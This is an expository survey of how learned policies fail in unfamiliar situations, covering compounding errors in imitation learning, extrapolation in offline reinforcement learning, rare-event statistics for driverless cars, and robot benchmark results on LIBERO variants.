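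The proof uses pairs of systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish well enough. Each system has its own demonstrator, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would leave both systems stable, but it would not copy the demonstrator. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing and acting at random both gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than all of them by the end.

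Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in systems that are not stable on their own, any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations will have exponentially growing error in the worst case. Plain behaviour cloning avoids this when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. These results concern the hardest cases, so they are compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that a walking robot with continuous actions showed no penalty for longer runs.

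### Action chunks and deliberate noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two ways to stop this growth. The first is to carry out actions in chunks, without checking the robot's state during a chunk. In a stable system, this gives deviations time to shrink before the policy responds to them again. In a simplified version of the robot arm example, the policy makes its bad correction once and the deviation then shrinks for seven steps, so 1 mm becomes 1.05 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.5 mm.

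For stable systems, long enough chunks of actions provably keep the total error within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is. The proof assumes that the policy plans each chunk with an internal model in which its own actions are stable, though that model need not match the real system. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action did not give the same benefit.

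Chunking made performance much worse on a simulated running robot that had no low-level controller to keep it stable. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations and record the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off its usual path, so the data include the expert's recoveries. Recording the noisy actions instead gave very poor results, because the policy learned to copy the noise.

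When the demonstrations mix clean and noisy data, the error bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the dynamics are smooth and the expert can recover from small pushes. In simulated running tasks, this method performed about as well as DAgger, even though it used only data collected before training. Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be unsuitable for robots that do very delicate work.

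| Analysis | What it measures | Main conditions | Growth of the bound with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Different actions, in the demonstrator's states | None on what happens after a mistake | T² |
| Ross and colleagues | Different actions, in the learner's states | The expert labels those states and can recover | uT |
| Foster and colleagues | Any different action in a run | Shared rule, consistent demonstrator, capped total reward | None |
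| Simchowitz and colleagues | Size of the error | Continuous actions, smooth and simple policy | At least exponential in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunks | Size of the error | Stable system | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise | Size of the error | Smooth system, expert who can recover | T |

### Actions whose value nobody checked

A reinforcement learner can also leave its data on purpose, because it looks for actions that are better than the recorded ones. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. When the learner has only a fixed dataset, a setting called offline reinforcement learning, it updates these estimates towards a target:

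$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount on future rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the maximum is dangerous because the action that attains it may never appear in the data at s′.

For example, suppose the data cover one action well, and its value is 5. Nine untried actions are each worth 3, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of these estimates will average about 6, so the learner will usually choose an untried action and receive 3. The inflated estimate also becomes part of the target for earlier states, so the error spreads backwards. An agent that could try the action would discover its true value, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't correct the estimate this way.

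Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem "extrapolation error" and demonstrated it on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

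Fujimoto and colleagues address this by generating actions similar to those in the data and choosing the best of them. Other methods lower the estimated value of actions the data does not support, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes. But better value estimates may not be enough. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that performance is often limited by how the policy is derived from the values and by how well it generalises to the states it encounters in use.

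### A robot trained in a faulty simulator

The same search for high rewards can exploit errors in a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what a robot will do next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the network and trained new versions on the 200 seconds of walking data that the original team had released, during which the robot never fell.

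Singh then trained policies inside three of the rebuilt simulators and tested them in a separate physics model. All three policies fell in every test, while a policy trained in the original team's simulator fell in 10% of tests. Yet inside their own simulators, the failed policies earned rewards of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the better policy. The rebuilt simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of runs.

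The failed policies had moved into situations where the simulators' errors favoured them. In simulation, these policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original team's walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the original simulator. These distances fit the explanation but do not prove that moving away from the training data caused the falls.

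Errors also compounded in the simulators' predictions. Singh compared networks trained only on recorded states with networks trained on eight steps of their own predictions. Those trained only on recorded states had 10% less error than the others one step ahead but five times as much after 368 steps, because their training had never included their own mistakes.

A simulator's accuracy on recorded walking did not reliably predict whether it could train a walking policy. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the original simulator. All of them predicted the physics model better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh did not test the policies on a real robot.

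### Uncertainty as hidden information

An agent can't always stay close to its data, since a new environment may differ from all the training ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that the agent should then treat what it is uncertain about as hidden information. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters by reading a map or looking through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn every map perfectly, so reading the map is always best. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of maps.

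The formal version starts with all the environments that fit the training data, weighted by probability. Each run takes place in one of them, drawn at random according to those weights, and the agent does not observe which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward in the real environment.

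The best policy for such a problem usually needs memory, because the results of early actions reveal which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent names the item of clothing in a photograph and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. A standard reinforcement learner kept making the same wrong guess. It had learned to name every training image correctly, so training did not teach it what to do after a mistake.

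Suppose a new photograph has a 64% chance of showing a shirt and a 36% chance of showing a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" never finishes in 36% of cases. One that remembers its mistake and tries "coat" next makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. An agent using this strategy answers "shirt" 57% of the time and makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

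Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical approximation, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. With 200 training levels per game, it scored higher on new levels than a standard method in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. The four policies represent the full range of possible environments crudely, and they have no memory of earlier attempts.

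Trying things out makes sense only when a wrong guess would do little harm. The car behind the truck full of traffic lights could drop back a little and check whether the lights keep moving with the truck. That would delay the car by a second or two, whereas braking hard to find out whether the lights are real could cause a crash.

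## Theory and counts: whether some environments always run short of precedents

Some environments quickly stop producing new situations. A machine that sorts eight kinds of coin encounters nearly everything it needs within an hour. Driverless cars still meet new situations after millions of miles. This may be because situations vary in so many independent ways that even the nearest stored case remains very different from the current one. Rare types of situation may also be so numerous that together they make up a noticeable share of events. New types may appear after the data are collected, and an opponent may look for situations the data missed.

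### Many independent features

Suppose that d independent features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, describe a situation. To have a stored case within about r of any new situation on every feature, a lookup policy needs roughly one case for each cell of side r:

$$N \approx (1/r)^{d}$$

Halving r multiplies the number of cases needed by 2^d, which is 4 for two features and 1,024 for ten. With ten features, collecting ten times as much data brings the nearest case only about 21% closer. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound for copying the nearest known situation that is proportional to distance, so it improves just as slowly.

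Regularities in the task can offset this. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) reviews a related result, that a model with m parameters can approximate any function of d variables with k bounded derivatives to an error of about m^(−k/d). With d = 10 and k = 1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many parameters, but with k = 5 it takes only 4 times as many. Neural networks have also performed well in very large state spaces. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the example of Go, which has around 10^360 possible states and which programs play at a superhuman level.

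The argument about convex hulls depends partly on how many features matter. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with many dimensions. If d is the number of dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the data contain more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 11 trillion for d = 100. They also examined an image network that represents each photograph internally with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs, but only 1% did when they used 30.

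Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the relevant space has far fewer dimensions. He trained networks on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in this compressed space most new images lay inside the hull. The two results are compatible because the compression can straighten curves. A point halfway along an arc is off the straight line between the arc's ends, and so outside their hull, but its position measured along the arc is still between theirs.

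With four to eight features, halving the distance takes 16 to 256 times as much data, which is sometimes feasible. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training images predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. But his networks only had to sort images into ten familiar classes, and the new images came from the same source as the training images. A few features could be enough for that task and still leave out whatever distinguishes a truck full of traffic lights from a junction.

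### Estimating the share of unseen types

Engineers can also sort situations into types, such as a cyclist at a junction or a horse on a motorway. The missing mass is the probability that the next event is of a type not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of it needs only the number of events, N, and the number of types that have appeared exactly once, K₁:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{N}$$

If 300 types appear once each in a log of 10,000 events, the estimated chance that the next event is of a new type is 3%. To see why, pick one of the 10,000 events at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new if no other event in the log shared its type, which is true of 300 of the 10,000. If the events are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so the next event has almost the same chance of being new.

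The algebra gives the same answer. If type i has probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N events is Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by N gives

$$\frac{E[K_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1},$$

which is exactly the expected missing mass after N − 1 events.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. The share of events that count as new can range from almost none, if all road users are one type, to nearly all, if every cyclist is a separate type. For a policy, two events should share a type only if the same action works in both. The estimate also assumes that events are independent. If a car saves 20 video frames of each event and counts every frame, no type appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero.

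*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that, even with independent events, no method can estimate the missing mass with a small relative error for every distribution. Good–Turing can fail, for example, when each type is half as common as the one before. Only a few types are then on the verge of appearing at any time, so the count of types seen exactly once stays small and noisy however long the log gets. Good–Turing does work for power laws, under which frequencies fall much more slowly. For those distributions, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) proves that no other estimator's error shrinks at a faster rate.

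### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if its rare types together keep a substantial share of the probability. In a common model, the k-th most frequent type has a probability proportional to k^(−s), with s greater than 1. After N events, the types still missing are mostly those with a probability below 1/N, which are those ranked beyond about N^(1/s). Adding up the probabilities beyond that rank gives

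$$M_N \propto \left(N^{1/s}\right)^{-(s-1)} = N^{-(s-1)/s}$$

Hutter derives the same rate for a learner that stores every labelled example and makes an error exactly when an item is new. The closer s is to 1, the less each additional event helps:

| s | Ten times the data divides the missing mass by | Data needed to divide it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 1,000 times as much |
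| 1.1 | 1.2 | 100 billion times as much |

By contrast, if there were only 1,000 types, all equally common, the missing mass would be about 0.005% after 10,000 events and would keep falling exponentially. With a heavy tail, the missing mass still approaches zero, but at s = 1.1 no realistic amount of data would bring it close.

A network might escape this if it could work out rare types from the parts they share with common ones. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested this idea on artificial data built by layers of rules, some much rarer than others. When deep networks had to classify whole sequences, the error fell at Hutter's rate after a long initial phase whose length depended on the layers. When networks had to predict the next symbol, the layered structure set the long-run rate, and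 the rarity of the rules affected only the details of how the error fell. Learning shared structure can therefore change how fast error falls as data is added, but not for every task.

### Why one-off cases are worth remembering

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that deleting events that happened only once, as an engineer might want to do when memory is limited, reduces accuracy when the tail is heavy. He counts a training example as memorised if the model predicts its label correctly when trained on it but probably would not have otherwise.

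A type that appears once in N examples might have a true frequency of about 1 in N, in which case it will probably come up again and is worth remembering, or it might be a freak event that will never recur. A learner cannot tell which from a single example. Since a heavy tail contains many types with a frequency near 1 in N, a learner that ignores types it has seen only once loses a lot of accuracy, while remembering the freak events does little harm.

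Feldman gives an example with 50,000 types, frequencies proportional to 1/k, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate that about 17% of new examples will be of an unseen type, since a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten.

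Feldman also points to networks trained with privacy protections that prevent them from memorising individual examples. These networks reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same networks without the protections. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites further support from image and language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. It also says memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong.

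### Counting rare events on the road

Waymo, a driverless-car company, has published a count of rare events in its own driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 6,391,012 miles for situations such as construction zones, debris on the road and vehicles cutting in. Automatic rules and a language model selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,100.

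This is not an estimate of the missing mass, because the searchers chose the categories in advance and Waymo's cars may have plenty of precedents for many construction zones. The search could also have missed situations that matched no rule. To apply Good–Turing, the team would have to group events that call for the same action into types and report how many types occurred exactly once.

Other datasets set the threshold for rarity very differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second driving scenes. It selects difficult conditions such as bad weather and road closures. It also ranks the kinds of scene in an older dataset by frequency and treats those outside the most common 80% as the long tail. Night driving, overtaking and changing lanes all count as rare under this rule. A policy's score on "long-tail" scenes therefore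 means little without the dataset's definition of the term.

Rarity also makes it hard to prove that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives

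$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving. Estimating a small probability p to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) trials (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). For a relative error of 10%, that is about 9 billion miles. Both figures assume that the software and the roads stay the same.

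### The curse of rarity

Rare events can be hard to learn from even when they are in the data. A network learns by computing a change to its parameters from each example in a batch and averaging those changes. Suppose one example in a million is relevant to avoiding crashes. The changes from the other 999,999 cancel out on average, but they still add noise. In the published version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng prove that keeping the irrelevant examples in the average makes its variance at least a million times larger than replacing their contributions with zero.

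The theorem assumes that the size of the suggested change does not depend on whether the event is rare. Liu and Feng consider this assumption most plausible early in training. They add that standard remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to 1. The problem gets worse as cars improve, since a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

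Liu and Feng argue that the rarity of dangerous events is what matters, and that a long tail in their distribution is not essential. That is reasonable for a known type of event, which engineers can search for and give more weight. The tail matters more for types nobody has seen. A single type with a probability of one in a million adds almost nothing to the missing mass (the total probability of unseen types), but 10,000 such types add up to 1%.

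### Changing worlds and deliberate opponents

Estimates of missing mass depend on the future resembling the log. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets and which a detector would generally class as pedestrians. Suppose the Good–Turing estimate from a city's log is 3%, and then scooters arrive and appear in 2% of events. The chance that the next event is of an unseen type rises to about 5%, but the estimate from the old log stays at 3%.

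If new types of events keep arriving, the shortage never ends. Suppose each month brings new types that make up 0.1% of events from then on, and engineers need three months to collect examples and retrain the car. At any moment, about 0.3% of events would have no precedent, however much older data the car has. Faster retraining would reduce that share.

The big world hypothesis gives another reason why an agent may never finish learning. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. The agent then cannot represent the best policy, according to a summary by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. With limited capacity, it has to discard some of what it learned, so it can lack a precedent for a situation it has already met.

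Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalise this by treating the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment must have more capacity than the agent. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires the states of 9 cells, and predicting it two steps ahead requires 25. They show that any agent that stops learning falls short of the best performance in their setting. This result depends on scoring agents by their ability to keep adapting, so it does not establish that a delivery robot in a stable warehouse would have to keep learning.

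A low missing mass does not protect a policy from an opponent who can find and bring about even one situation in which the policy fails. If a policy fails in one situation in a million, chance will rarely produce that situation, but an opponent who knows about it can produce it every time, as people have done against superhuman Go programs. Abrecht and colleagues describe a similar attack on cars, in which someone adds a patch to a scene so that a detector misses a stop sign.

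The psychologist Robin Hogarth (2001), in *Educating Intuition*, called a learning environment kind if experience there is a good guide to later decisions, and wicked if that experience is misleading. His best-known example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined each patient's tongue by hand without washing in between, so he spread the disease he was predicting. The physician had many cases to learn from, and each one made him more confident. A driverless car's log could mislead in the same way if, for example, safety drivers always took over before a bad decision had consequences.

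### Novelty's share of failures

A small missing mass can still account for most failures. If ν is the share of situations that are novel, and the policy fails in a fraction f_new of those and f_old of the familiar ones, its overall failure rate is

$$F = \nu f_{\text{new}} + (1-\nu) f_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is novel and the policy fails in half of those, but in only 1 in 100,000 of the familiar ones. Out of a million situations, it fails in 500 novel ones and about 10 familiar ones, so novelty causes 98% of the failures. The possible improvements then differ greatly in value:

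| Change | Failures per million situations |
|---|---|
| None | 510 |
| No failures in familiar situations | 500 |
| Ten times the data, s = 1.1 | 416 |
| Ten times the data, s = 2 | 168 |
| Failures in novel situations cut from 50% to 5% | 60 |

With these numbers, a fallback that works in 95% of novel situations prevents more failures than ten times as much data would, even with the lighter tail. The numbers are invented, and real situations do not divide neatly into novel and familiar. The formula also counts all failures equally. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare, severe event can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one, so a fuller version would weight each failure by its harm.

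### Making rare events artificially

If rare events take too long to collect, engineers can simulate them. O'Kelly and colleagues built a motorway simulator in which the other cars imitate drivers recorded on real roads. Their method, importance sampling, generates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then gives those runs less weight to correct for this. If an aggressive cut-in would normally happen in 1 run in 10,000 but the simulator produces it in 1 run in 10, each of those runs counts for a thousandth as much. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation.

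The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed frequencies, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting accident rate is meaningful only if real traffic behaviour can be estimated. Importance sampling also searches only the conditions the simulator can represent. It can find an unlucky combination of speeds and gaps between cars, but not an encounter with a horse if the simulator doesn't include horses.

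Generative video models widen the range of scenes available for training driving policies. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with real recordings of rare events, such as dashcam videos. Many show only the view ahead, but the policies take input from several cameras. Their system estimates how the recording car moved, then generates the five missing side and rear views.

They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model for driving, and tested it in a simulator on rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. The original model collided in 58.8% of the tests. Further training on 10,000 randomly chosen driving recordings cut the collision rate to 11.1%. Adding rare events with generated views cut the rate to 0%, as did adding the same kind of events with real footage from every camera.

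Most of the improvement thus came from ordinary recordings. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 18 test scenes, in which case the generated views removed two collisions. When Liu and colleagues also added rare events from Waymo's dataset, the collision rate rose to 5.6%, or about one scene. The experiment is better evidence that generated views can substitute for missing cameras than that they solve the problem of rare events, because a real camera had still recorded every event in the training data.

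Some driving simulators instead create whole drives using world models, which are networks that generate how a scene develops. Liu and colleagues note that these simulators rely heavily on detailed inputs such as three-dimensional layouts of the scene. An engineer could use one to place a horse on a motorway without waiting for a real case, but someone has to think of that case first, and the simulator can't be used to work out how often horses appear on real motorways. A world model may also get the physics wrong when it generates an event unlike its training data, and a policy could learn to exploit the error, as Singh's walking robots did in their rebuilt simulators.

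## Experiments with robots and controllers: changing one condition at a time

Experimenters can create an unfamiliar situation on purpose. They train a policy on a fixed set of demonstrations and measure how often it succeeds under the conditions in which those demonstrations were recorded. Then they change one thing, such as the camera angle, and measure again. If nothing else differs, the change explains any drop in success. Experimenters can rarely draw that conclusion from driving logs, because the weather, traffic and road layout tend to change together.

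### LIBERO and two harder versions

Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) describes its four suites of ten tasks each, which come with demonstrations by human operators. The Spatial suite varies the layout, Object varies the things to pick up, Goal varies what the robot should do, and Long has tasks with several stages.

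In the standard test, nearly every situation has a close precedent in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test keeps the instructions, objects and backgrounds from training, and shifts the starting positions too little for a person to notice.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built 10,030 variants of the tasks by changing one of seven things:

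- the position, distance or angle of the main camera
- the arm's starting pose
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the table and background
- image quality, for example by adding blur
- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target.

LIBERO-PRO includes two stronger changes. In its main position test, an object the robot needs swaps places with another. In its task test, the scene comes from training but the robot has a different task, such as picking up another object. The parts are all familiar and only the combination is new, as with the truck full of traffic lights.

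### The 2025 results

OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA), succeeded in 76.5% of the standard tests but only 15.6% of the LIBERO-Plus variants. Changes to the camera and the starting pose lowered success rates the most across the models that Fei and colleagues tested. The success rate of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2% to 13.8% when the camera changed and to 6.0% when the arm started in a different pose.

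OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 56.4% of the camera tests with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 10.4% without one. Moving the main camera leaves the wrist view unchanged, so part of the input still resembles the training data.

Fei and colleagues also made two changes at once. Suppose one change alone preserves 80% of a model's successes and another preserves 50%. If the effects were independent, both together would preserve 40%. The measured rates were consistently lower than this calculation predicts, so tests of single changes can make a policy look more robust than it is.

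π0 and its successor π0.5 solve more than 90% of the standard tasks, but Zhou and colleagues found that both nearly collapsed on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, as did OpenVLA. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 had a success rate of 0.38, while the other two scored 0.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen a lot. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists 88.0% for ACoT-VLA, among the highest totals reported. But that model had trained on LIBERO-Plus data, so these kinds of change were not new to it. *CogACT2* (2026) lists 84.4% for π0.5 after fine-tuning on the standard tasks alone. However, π0.5 had also learned from a large collection of other robot data, which may contain precedents for some of the changes.

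The table shows success rates in per cent. The last column comes from *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose model takes a video of the recent past as input.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | SimpleMemVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| Starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 31.9 | 73.6 | 68.4 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 68.6 |
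| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| Image quality | 15.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| All tests | 15.6 | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 78.4 |

Camera changes remain harder than lighting changes for most of these models, but not all. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% under camera changes and 53.5% under lighting changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for new starting poses but 60.9% for camera changes. It also gives a total of 87.8%, but its seven separate scores average about 83% when weighted by the number of tests of each kind, so the total may be too high.

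Another reason small differences between totals mean little is that the instruction in LIBERO-Plus can include a leftover label that names the change. *ELMO* (2026) describes removing these labels, whereas Yin and colleagues left them in.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tests into five levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, Yin and colleagues' model scored 90.5%, 88.1%, 83.4%, 74.3% and 56.3%. Fei and colleagues set the levels by how often four earlier models succeeded, so the hardest tests are the ones those models failed most often, which may not be the ones furthest from the training data. The image-quality tests are more direct, because their severity is a property of the image. The model succeeded 93% of the time in light fog, 80% in medium fog and 39% in heavy fog. Motion blur did less harm, with 76% success at its worst. Yin and colleagues suggest that this kind of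 blur leaves the overall layout visible.

LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes are still much harder. CogACT2 lists the model Cosmos Policy at 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus but 0.9% on LIBERO-PRO's position changes. An average can hide this difficulty when it includes easier tests. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports an average of 57.9% for a model that succeeds in 8.8% of position tests and 5.0% of task tests. Unchanged tasks and reworded instructions raise that average.

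Some newer systems do much better. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), a policy built on video prediction averages 45.0% across position and task changes, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. Progress on one kind of change does not always carry over to the other. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a system called GaP practiced in an adversarial game and then succeeded in 63.5% of position tests but only 1.0% of task tests.

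### Instructions that make no difference

One cause of these failures is that a robot can often work out its task from the picture alone. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on LIBERO with the instructions hidden:

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

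Each scene goes with one task in the first three suites, but several tasks share the same scene in the Goal suite. A robot that picked one of ten tasks at random would be right 10% of the time, which is close to the 9.8% that Lian and colleagues measured.

They explain this with Bayes' rule. Let v be the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\times\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

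If every picture v in the training data goes with exactly one instruction ℓ, then p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) are both 1 for any action a in the data. By Bayes' rule, p(a | v, ℓ) then equals p(a | v), which does not depend on the instruction. A policy can therefore fit such data perfectly while ignoring the instruction. Lian and colleagues call this a vision shortcut.

Rewording instructions barely hurt some models' performance, probably because the instructions had little influence on their actions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success in the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements as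 before.

The shortcut is only part of the explanation. A model has to use the instruction to do well on the Goal suite's standard tasks, and π0.5 solves 98% of them. Yet it solved only 2% of the suite's changed tasks in the Video Prediction Policy 2 comparison. It may have learned to use instructions to choose among the ten tasks it had practised, without learning to do anything else in the same scene.

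As a remedy, Lian and colleagues reward a policy during training when its actions make the instruction easier to guess. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on a simulated test that looked unlike the training videos.

### Reaching for a remembered position

Another cause of failure is that the arm moves to where the object was in training. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they moved objects progressively farther, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond a shift of 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. A lookup policy that replayed the nearest demonstration would make the same mistake.

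In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the fault lies in locating the object or in moving to it. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict object positions from OpenVLA-OFT's internal features. In 300 runs with altered layouts, they compared the probe's error with the gripper's distance from the object's true position when the gripper first closed.

| Runs | Probe's error | Gripper's distance from the object |
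|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In the failed runs, the model's internal features gave a much better estimate of the object's position than its movement did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model locates the object but fails to turn that location into the right movement. This conclusion is probably too strong, because the probe's error also tripled in failed runs, and a gripper that closed 10 cm from a bottle would usually miss it.

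The remedy uses the probe while the robot works. If the robot fails to grasp an object, the system pushes the gripper back and lets it try again. After a second failure in the same area, it steers the gripper away from that area. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's total on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1% without retraining the model.

### Training on corrected failures

To give a policy examples of recovering from mistakes, Zheng and colleagues let a version of π0.5 attempt tasks in a simulator and recorded its failures. A motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm, then computed corrections, and the researchers added the corrected runs to the training data. DAgger is similar, but an expert provides the corrections.

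They also trained a second action generator on the uncorrected failures. As the robot generates a movement, one generator proposes a direction based on successes and the other a direction based on failures. The system subtracts the failure direction, multiplied by

$$\lambda = \alpha\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions and α sets the overall strength. If the directions agree, λ is zero and nothing changes. This matters early in a task, when good and bad attempts often begin with the same reach towards the object. If the directions are opposite, λ is 2α.

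Zheng and colleagues tested the result on three tasks with unfamiliar objects or cluttered tables, with 75 runs of each:

| Task | Successful demonstrations only | With corrected failures | With failure guidance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cylinder of a new shape and colour | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes among other objects | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit into a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

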